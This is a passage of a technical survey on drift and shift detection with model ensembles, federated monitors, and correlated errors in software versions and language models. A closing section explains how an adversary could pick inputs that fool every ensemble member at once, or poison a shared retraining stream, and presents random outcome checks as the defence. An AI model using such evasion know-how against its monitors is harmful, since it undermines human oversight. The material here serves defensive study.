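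*FLARE* (Chow, Raza and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system for cheap sensors that can run a small neural network but cannot train it. A client trains the network and installs it on its sensors. Each sensor then uses a KS test to compare the network's current confidence scores with those from the client's test data. If the KS result has risen by at least 0.2 since the previous check, the sensor sends its raw data to the client for retraining. Otherwise it sends nothing. The client needs outcomes to retrain the network, but the sensors can detect a shift without them.

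Chow and colleagues tested FLARE on images of handwritten digits with four clients and 32 sensors. They corrupted one sensor's images in three ways, one after another, and measured how long the sensor took to send its new data. They compared FLARE with two fixed schedules.

| Method | First change | Second change | Third change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send data every 900 s | 7 s | 223 s | 415 s | 215 s |
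| Send data every 2,800 s | 2,324 s | 2,615 s | 113 s | 1,684 s |
| FLARE | 22 s | 15 s | 3 s | 13 s |

The delays under the fixed schedules are the time until the next scheduled message, because those schedules do not detect changes. If changes came at random times, the average delays would be about 450 and 1,400 seconds. FLARE also sent less than a fifth as much data as a fixed schedule. Most of that reduction came from the 31 sensors whose images had not changed. The affected sensor sent about as much as it did on the slower schedule, so the reduction would be smaller if every sensor's images changed at once.

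Three abrupt changes at one sensor are not much evidence, and the study gives no false-alarm rate. The rule also compares each KS result only with the one before, so a result that rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 would never trigger a message.

The successor system, *FLAME* (Mavromatis, De Feo and Khan, 2024), sets its threshold from the data. A sensor reports drift when the KS result is more than three standard deviations above its average since the last reported drift. The threshold adapts to noisy sensors, but a steady rise in the KS result that began right after the last report would raise the threshold just as fast. When a client retrains, FLAME keeps some data from earlier conditions so that the model does not lose accuracy under them.

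Mavromatis and colleagues tested FLAME on an Android malware classifier trained on apps from 2014 and run on apps from 2015 to 2021. Without retraining, the classifier's F1 score fell by about 20% after a few months. In a test with one client and one device, FLAME transferred about 13 GB and FLARE almost 22 GB, with similar F1 scores. In a test with eight clients and 32 devices, FLAME performed about as well as monthly retraining and transferred almost 66% less data. It also transferred 33% less than a standard detector that applies a KS test to a sliding window.

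FLARE and FLAME reduce communication by sending raw data less often. In *FedDAA* (Peng and Tang, 2025), each client instead sends a summary of its data, made by averaging the model's outputs over its examples of each class. With ten classes, this gives a table of 100 numbers, or 400 bytes. The server groups similar tables. If a client's old and new tables fall in different groups, the system diagnoses a concept shift and the client trains only on its new data; otherwise it uses its old data too. Average accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher than with earlier methods on three image datasets.

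This diagnosis is imperfect because a pure covariate shift can also change the table, which describes how the model responds to typical inputs of each class. If a client's dog photographs are now taken at night, the model's average output for dogs may change even though the photographs still show dogs. Building the tables also requires known outcomes.

*Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (Li, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer summary of statistics on the model's internal features, with some random noise to protect privacy. The summary is at most 0.35% of the size of the weights, or 140 KB for a model with ten million weights. The server matches each client with earlier clients that had similar data and combines their models. Accuracy was up to 12 points higher than with the best alternative. A new client without outcomes sends only the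 part of the summary that describes its inputs, so the server can't detect a pure concept shift in that client's data.

### How sharing erodes diversity

Weights are among the largest messages members can send, and averaging them removes the diversity the ensemble needs. After a round of ordinary federated learning, every client has the same model, so the disagreement rate is zero on any input. Members with different parameterisations cannot take part, because their weights do not correspond to one another and so cannot be meaningfully averaged.

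Members can instead share how probable they consider each hypothesis. *Distributed Learning with Partial Information Sharing* (Rao and Vyavahare, 2024) studies a network of agents that each see only part of the evidence. For each hypothesis, an agent takes the lowest probability that it or any neighbour assigns, then rescales the results to add up to 1, so one agent with the right evidence can rule out a hypothesis for the whole network.

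To save bandwidth, each agent sends its probability for only one randomly chosen hypothesis at a time. Rao and Vyavahare prove that every agent still identifies the true hypothesis eventually. The guaranteed speed at which the network rejects a false hypothesis depends on the agent best able to tell it from the true one. The random choice is essential, because agents that always share the same hypothesis do not learn the truth.

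The proof also assumes that one hypothesis is true and stays true. Suppose that after a day at 30 °C, a warm district assigns probabilities of 0% to the line, 1% to the floor and 99% to the V-shape. A cool district, where all three members fit equally well, assigns each a probability of one third. After one exchange, the cool district's probabilities are 0%, 3% and 97%, so it is almost certain of the V-shape without any observations of its own to support that. The V-shape's prediction is 26 units too high at 30 °C.

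Repeated sharing can make such a mistake look even better supported. Suppose one district has evidence that favours the V-shape by 3 to 1, and a second district has none. The second adopts the first's odds and sends them back. If the first treats them as independent evidence, its odds become 9 to 1, although nobody has observed anything new. A fusion centre avoids this if it counts the evidence from each observation only once.

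*The Cost of Consensus* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repeated sharing in a simulated search. The agents look for a target rather than monitor models, but they face a similar choice about when to send. Four identical agents start in the corners of a 50 × 50 grid and have 200 steps to find the hidden target. Each sees only the cells within two steps of it, so alone it could cover at most 40% of the grid. Each agent keeps a probability that the target is in each cell and always moves towards the most likely one.

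The study compared four ways of communicating. In the first three, agents sent nothing, their best guess at every step, or their five likeliest cells with probabilities at every step. In the fourth, an example of event-triggered communication, they sent their five likeliest cells with probabilities only when their uncertainty, measured as entropy, had changed by at least 0.20 nats since their last message. The table shows the results when at least three agents had to reach the target and the network was perfect.

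| What agents sent | Successful searches | Messages per search | Failures in which the agents agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 0 | – |
| Best guess, every step | 39% | 1,891 | 97% |
| Five likeliest cells, every step | 63% | 1,622 | 99% |
| Five likeliest cells, after a change in entropy | 72% | 24 | 9% |

Event-triggered sending cut message traffic by more than 98%, from about 57 KB per search to less than 1 KB. When agents sent their probabilities at every step, they were nearly always in close agreement when a search failed, because a confident agent pulled the others towards its guess and they then reinforced it. With fewer messages, the agents usually still disagreed when a search failed, so an observer could have seen that something was wrong. Successful searches took slightly longer, averaging 104 steps instead of 96.

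Sending fewer messages was not enough by itself. With a much lower trigger of 0.05 nats, the agents sent only 51 messages per search, about 97% fewer than without a trigger, but they still agreed in 63% of failures. An operator who looked only at bandwidth would have thought the lower trigger nearly as good as the higher one.

A monitor might not benefit as much. The agents differed only in where they had been, while the members of a diverse ensemble also differ in form, and those differences remain after the machines exchange probabilities, as long as the machines keep every member running. The target also never moved, so the study did not test how quickly agents detect a change. An entropy trigger could be a poor choice for detecting one. If one extreme day moves a machine from 99% probability on the line to 99% on the V-shape, its entropy stays the same, so it sends nothing. A trigger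 based on the change in the probabilities would detect this.

### Broadcasting a new hypothesis after a disruption

Alshammari and Bennis (2026), in *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems*, have agents communicate mainly when their own predictions fail. All the agents share a list of possible states of the environment, and each keeps track of which ones fit its observations. After a disruption, the procedure is roughly as follows:

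1. An agent registers a contradiction when its prediction error has exceeded a limit in a set number of recent steps. A single bad reading is usually not enough.
2. It explores to collect evidence that separates the possible states.
3. It revises its set of possible states, and can restore ones it had ruled out.
4. It broadcasts the revision to its neighbours, who update their own sets.

The messages can be tiny because every agent already has the list. In one of the paper's examples, the environment is a row of three cells, each black or white, so three bits can identify any of the eight states. In a simulation of abrupt network disruptions, the method outperformed the baselines.

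The same approach would let one machine signal to nine others which member now predicts best. If they already have that member, its name takes one byte. If it is a new neural network with ten million weights, the machine must send 360 MB in total, possibly while the disruption is also affecting the connections between machines. This is a practical reason to install diverse members in advance and to keep the unselected ones after a switch, since each takes only 40 MB to store.

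A shared list can also omit the correct model. On the utility's hot days, all three members fail the absolute test of fit, but a protocol that can only name the best member would still broadcast the V-shape. The protocol needs at least one more message to report that no member fits.

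## How much independent evidence the members provide

Some changes have no effect on the members' predictions, so a fusion centre can miss them even if it receives every message on time. Suppose a new tariff lowers the utility's demand by 15 units at every temperature. On a 5 °C day demand is now 65, but the line, the floor and the V-shape all still predict 80. On an 18 °C day their predictions differ by up to 16 units, as they did before the tariff, so the spread is no evidence that anything has changed.

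Competition between the members does not help on cold days either, because all three have the same residual. Testing the residuals themselves is much more useful. With daily noise of 5 units, the absolute test of fit rejects all three members on about 39% of cold days, and a CUSUM designed to detect a fall of 15 units raises an alarm in two or three days. But both tests work just as well with a single member.

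### The limit without outcomes

If the inputs keep their distribution and only the outcomes change, no monitor without outcomes can detect the change. The proof compares a world in which nothing changes with one in which only p(y | x) changes:

1. Before deployment, the monitor has the models, the old data and its thresholds. These are the same in both worlds.
2. After deployment, it receives only inputs, which have the same distribution in both worlds.
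3. It computes everything else from these, including predictions, confidence, disagreement rates and any critics it trains on the new batch. All of these therefore have the same distribution in both worlds too.
4. The probability of an alarm by any given time is thus the same in both worlds.

A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% per batch will raise an alarm on 5% of batches after the change, regardless of how many members it has or how much they differ.

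The limit applies only if the inputs keep their whole distribution, including the order in which they occur. Many concept shifts eventually change that distribution. If the utility's models also used yesterday's demand as an input, the tariff would change the inputs on its second day, though that input is an outcome observed one day late.

Solozobov proposes seven kinds of indicator for the blind period. A monitor can compute four of them (shifts in scores, shifts in features, uncertainty, and disagreement between models) from the inputs and the models alone, so the limit applies to all four. The other three need further information, such as data from operational processes or automatic substitutes for the missing outcomes. Solozobov also warns that accuracy estimates based on a model's confidence are typically too high after a concept shift, which is when the operator most needs them to be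 right.

### The effective number of members

Members can also make correlated errors without being identical. Suppose each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The average of n such errors has variance σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The average of m independent errors would have variance σ²/m, so n correlated members are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, derive this formula for groups of language models that vote on an answer. It goes back to work by the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965.

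| Correlation | 3 members | 10 members | 100 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.5, ten members are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of members can be worth more than two.

The same formula gives the increase in detection delay when noise is correlated. In the example of ten districts whose demand rises by 1.6 units on the same day, the delay was 18 days when the districts sent full scores and their noise was independent. If the noise in each pair of districts has a correlation of 0.5, the ten districts provide only 1.8 times as much evidence as one. The best possible delay is then about 101 days, compared with 184 for a single district.

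Correlation also makes the spread between members understate their error, because the part of the error that all members share cancels out of the spread. With ten members and a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of their average error is 0.55σ². An operator who estimated this variance from the spread, treating the members as independent, would get 0.05σ² on average. The typical error would be more than three times as large as the operator expected.

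### Inputs that are hard for every member

Errors can be correlated even when the people who build the members never meet. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote, a method called N-version programming. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens when some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all the versions that programmers might write that fail on input x. Two independently written versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

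E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

which is the square of the mean failure rate plus the variance of θ across inputs. The failures are independent only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose all failures occur on 2% of inputs, and each version fails on a random half of them. Each version then fails on 1% of inputs overall. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would both fail on one input in 10,000. Instead, they both fail on one in 200, 50 times as often. The correlation between their failures is 0.49, so ten such versions provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones.

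Even much milder variation between inputs greatly reduces the benefit of voting. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail, and the mean failure rate is 0.02%. A majority vote among five versions lowers the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but would lower it by a factor of more than 100,000 if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, while five would be enough if failures were independent. On any input where more than half of all versions would fail, adding voters makes a wrong result more likely.

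Disagreement is more robust than a vote in this respect, because a vote can fail when most members are wrong, while disagreement misses an error only if every member makes the same mistake. The effective number of members doesn't determine how often this happens. In the first column of the table below, ten members each fail independently half the time on a hard 2% of inputs. In the second, all ten fail together on about 0.5% of inputs, a common-mode failure, and otherwise each fails independently about 0.5% of the time.

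| | Hard inputs | Common-mode failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each member | 1% | 1% |
| Inputs on which two given members both fail | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Effective number of members | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Inputs on which all ten fail | 1 in 51,200 | 1 in 200 |
| Share of one member's failures that the other nine all share | 0.2% | 50% |

In the first column, another member gives the right answer on nearly every input that the deployed model gets wrong. In the second, half of the deployed model's failures may cause no disagreement. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result that, with three or more models, the error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the models fail together. An operator has to measure that rate directly, on cases with known outcomes.

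Members can also fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) summarises a later model by Littlewood and Miller, in which the two versions come from different design methods. Each method has its own θ, and the covariance between the two θs replaces the variance. If the two methods fail on disjoint sets of inputs, the covariance is negative and the two versions never fail together. This is a theoretical reason to give members different parameterisations, since changing the method can move the failures to other inputs, whereas adding teams or random seeds leaves θ unchanged.

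### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested independence directly. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

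Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from California failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, that pair would be expected to share fewer than one.

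The shared faults came from natural mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, forming an angle of either 0° or 180°. About half of all faults affected at least two programs.

Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove unusual faults more easily than common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models how debugging makes each version more reliable but can make the versions less diverse. Retraining every member of an ensemble on the same past failures could have a similar effect.

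The experiment covered one short program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures implies, not that it fails. Supporters of the method still criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what the experiment had done.

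Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs. Establishing with 95% confidence that two versions fail together less than once in a billion cases would require about three billion test cases without a joint failure.

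### Correlated errors of language models

Large language models provide a modern version of this experiment, with separate companies in place of separate students. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, because models that all gave the true answer would be counted as sharing an error.

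More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In a regression on the first dataset, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to the rate at which two models made the same mistake, while raising just one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added about 5 points. Choosing members from different companies is therefore a weak safeguard against shared errors if all the members are highly accurate.

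Forecasts of real events show even higher correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At that correlation, the three models provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger panel of nine models from seven developers. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with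 the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

The panel looks considerably more useful as a source of warnings than as a way to improve accuracy by voting. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on only 29 of those, so about 251 of the panel's 280 errors came with at least some disagreement. The panel was wrong on 9% of the unanimous items and on 37% of the rest. Disagreement is still a crude warning, because the judges disagreed on more than two thirds of all items, often on ones that people also find ambiguous.

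*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Common-mode failures matter more as the pool grows. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail on 2.1%, and one with a separate correlation for every pair predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems the estimate is imprecise, but the true rate is very likely above 3%.

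### Accuracy and correlation

Lowering the correlation is not always the best way to reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

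p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models each have an error rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 4.2% of inputs. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured almost exactly this change in correlation. They tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, mostly using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which models were paired mattered far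 more than whether they came from different families.

They also found a way to prove that models share some errors, even without outcomes. They gave the models pairs of claims in which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. In the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and the contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

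Known constraints can also expose errors in numerical predictions. At 30 °C the utility's line predicts a demand of −20, which must be wrong because demand cannot be negative. This is consistent with the limit on what can be detected without outcomes. The constraint shows that a fixed model is wrong on a given input, whenever that input arrives, but it cannot reveal the tariff, because the tariff changes neither the inputs nor the predictions.

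### One larger model instead of an ensemble

If ten members provide only as much independent evidence as two, an operator might do better to spend the same money on one larger model. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this for image classifiers in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, comparing ordinary deep ensembles with a wide range of single networks.

Their first test measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 − Σp², where the sum runs over the probabilities of all classes. The uncertainty of an ensemble's average prediction is then exactly the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between them, which measures disagreement. If two members both give each of two classes a probability of 0.5, all the uncertainty is in the first part, whereas if each is certain of a different class, it is all in the second.

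The members disagreed more on shifted images, as earlier research had found, but they were also individually less certain about those images. When Abe and colleagues compared original and shifted images with the same average uncertainty, the members disagreed almost equally on both. The differences were a few percent at most or not statistically significant.

The second test measured robustness to shifted images. A single network's accuracy on ordinary images largely determines its accuracy on shifted ones. The ensembles followed the same relationship, so they were more accurate on shifted images only to the extent that they were more accurate on ordinary ones. Ensembles of mixed architectures did no better.

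In a third comparison, an ensemble of four small networks and one wider network had almost identical errors on both ordinary and shifted images. Both also outperformed a single small network on mostly the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on shifted ones. Abe and colleagues matched the two by performance, not by the computing they required. They point to other studies in which a large model and an ensemble with a similar number of parameters perform about equally well, and suggest that the choice may depend on the computing budget. They also acknowledge that a single model that matches an ensemble is not always easy to train.

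### Forcing strong members to differ

The next study, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, asked whether more diversity would help. The researchers trained 574 ensembles with losses that either rewarded or penalised differences between members. The effect depended on the size of the networks:

- **Small networks.** Rewarding diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles.
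- **Large networks.** Rewarding diversity made 61% of 134 ensembles worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. Penalising it left 74% of 149 ensembles about as good or better.

On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs, the strongest reward for diversity lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%.

This is because large classifiers are already right and confident about most inputs. If every member gives the correct class a probability near 1, the members can differ only if at least one of them gets worse. Members that predict numbers can differ more without hurting the ensemble, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Large ensembles that predict numbers did sometimes benefit from the reward.

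Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles from existing networks. Mixing architectures helped slightly, but using stronger members helped much more, even though stronger members gave more similar answers.

These experiments rewarded diversity on the training data, where the correct answers are known. D-BAT and DivDis reward it on unlabelled inputs from outside the training data, where members can differ without contradicting any known answer. Abe and colleagues recognise this exception. They reviewed earlier research and found clear gains only with small networks or additional training data.

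Later results are mixed. Rosales and colleagues found that, on images with lines drawn across them, a small transformer also beat a convolutional network with about twice as many parameters, by 55% to 40%. Changing the architecture can therefore help more than using a larger model of the same kind. But the transformer is a single model, so this result doesn't necessarily support using several. When they combined 14 networks into 364 ensembles of three, majority voting usually did worse than the best member.

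Chen found that an ensemble of different language models beat repeated answers from one model when the members were about equally good. But on Chen's tasks, combining models rarely beat the single best one unless the system could predict which model to trust on each question.

### From prediction quality to shift detection

Members that predict badly can still give a good warning, as the utility's members do at 30 °C. Findings that ensembles are no more accurate than larger models therefore have little bearing on detection.

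The result about uncertainty is different. Let U be the members' average uncertainty about an input and V their disagreement. If V has the same distribution before and after a shift for every value of U, the likelihood ratio for the pair is

p₁(U, V) / p₀(U, V) = p₁(U) / p₀(U),

where p₀ describes the old data and p₁ the new. A test that already uses U would then gain nothing from V. The measured distributions were only nearly equal, so a large batch might still contain some extra evidence. U is also an average over several members, and a single network would provide a noisier version of it. Even so, this is a serious objection to monitors that rely on ordinary deep ensembles. It fits the results of Zollicoffer and colleagues, whose single world model raised far fewer false alarms than a five-member ensemble.

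The objection is weaker for members with different forms. The utility's three members all assume the same noise at every temperature, so U never changes. The warning comes entirely from their disagreement, with the spread growing from 0 at 15.5 °C to 112 at 30 °C. Abe and colleagues show that exact Bayesian inference, which weighs every function that could have produced the data, gives more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs at the same level of uncertainty. The weakness therefore comes from how ordinary deep ensembles make their members differ. The paper's uncertainty test also left out the kind of critics, trained on the new batch, that gave Detectron its advantage over an ordinary ensemble.

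The utility could also replace its three members with a single model that includes them all, by giving the earlier form an adjustable slope c above 16 °C. After a few hot days, the utility can estimate c, and the model can then forecast better than any of the three. Before then, the model gives only one prediction, based on an arbitrary value of c. Engineers could get a warning by computing predictions for many values of c, but they would then be using an ensemble again.

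Some larger models can provide several predictions with few or no extra parameters. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2022) studies reinforcement-learning agents that have a world model and a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a state. The agent can apply the value function directly to the current state. It can also use the world model to simulate one or more steps, add up the predicted rewards and apply the value function to the state it reaches. If both parts are accurate, all these estimates agree, so large differences are a sign of an unfamiliar state. The estimates all use the same two networks, so adding more estimates does not add parameters, but an error in the value function affects all of them. The paper aims to show that the signal is useful and does not claim that it outperforms a separate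 ensemble.

Recent evidence also suggests that a single model can find errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that two models had both accepted. The detector worked as well with activations from one model as with activations from both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best such detector scored 0.82 on familiar datasets, but scores fell to between 0.64 and 0.66 on new ones. A detector like this could therefore become unreliable after a shift.

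### Inputs chosen by an adversary

All these correlations describe inputs that arrive by chance, but an adversary can choose inputs on which the members give the same wrong answer. In the earlier example with hard inputs, all ten members fail on only one input in 51,200, which may be negligible in ordinary use. An attacker who finds such inputs can send only those. The members' average error rate and correlation don't protect against this, and neither does a low disagreement rate.

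Solozobov distinguishes evasion, in which attackers keep their inputs looking ordinary, from poisoning, in which they corrupt the data a model learns from. Poisoning can affect every member at once if all the members retrain on the same data stream.

Checking the true outcomes of randomly chosen cases is a partial defence, because an attacker cannot predict which cases the operator will check. If 1% of inputs are successful attacks, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one. The same checks would also reveal the tariff.
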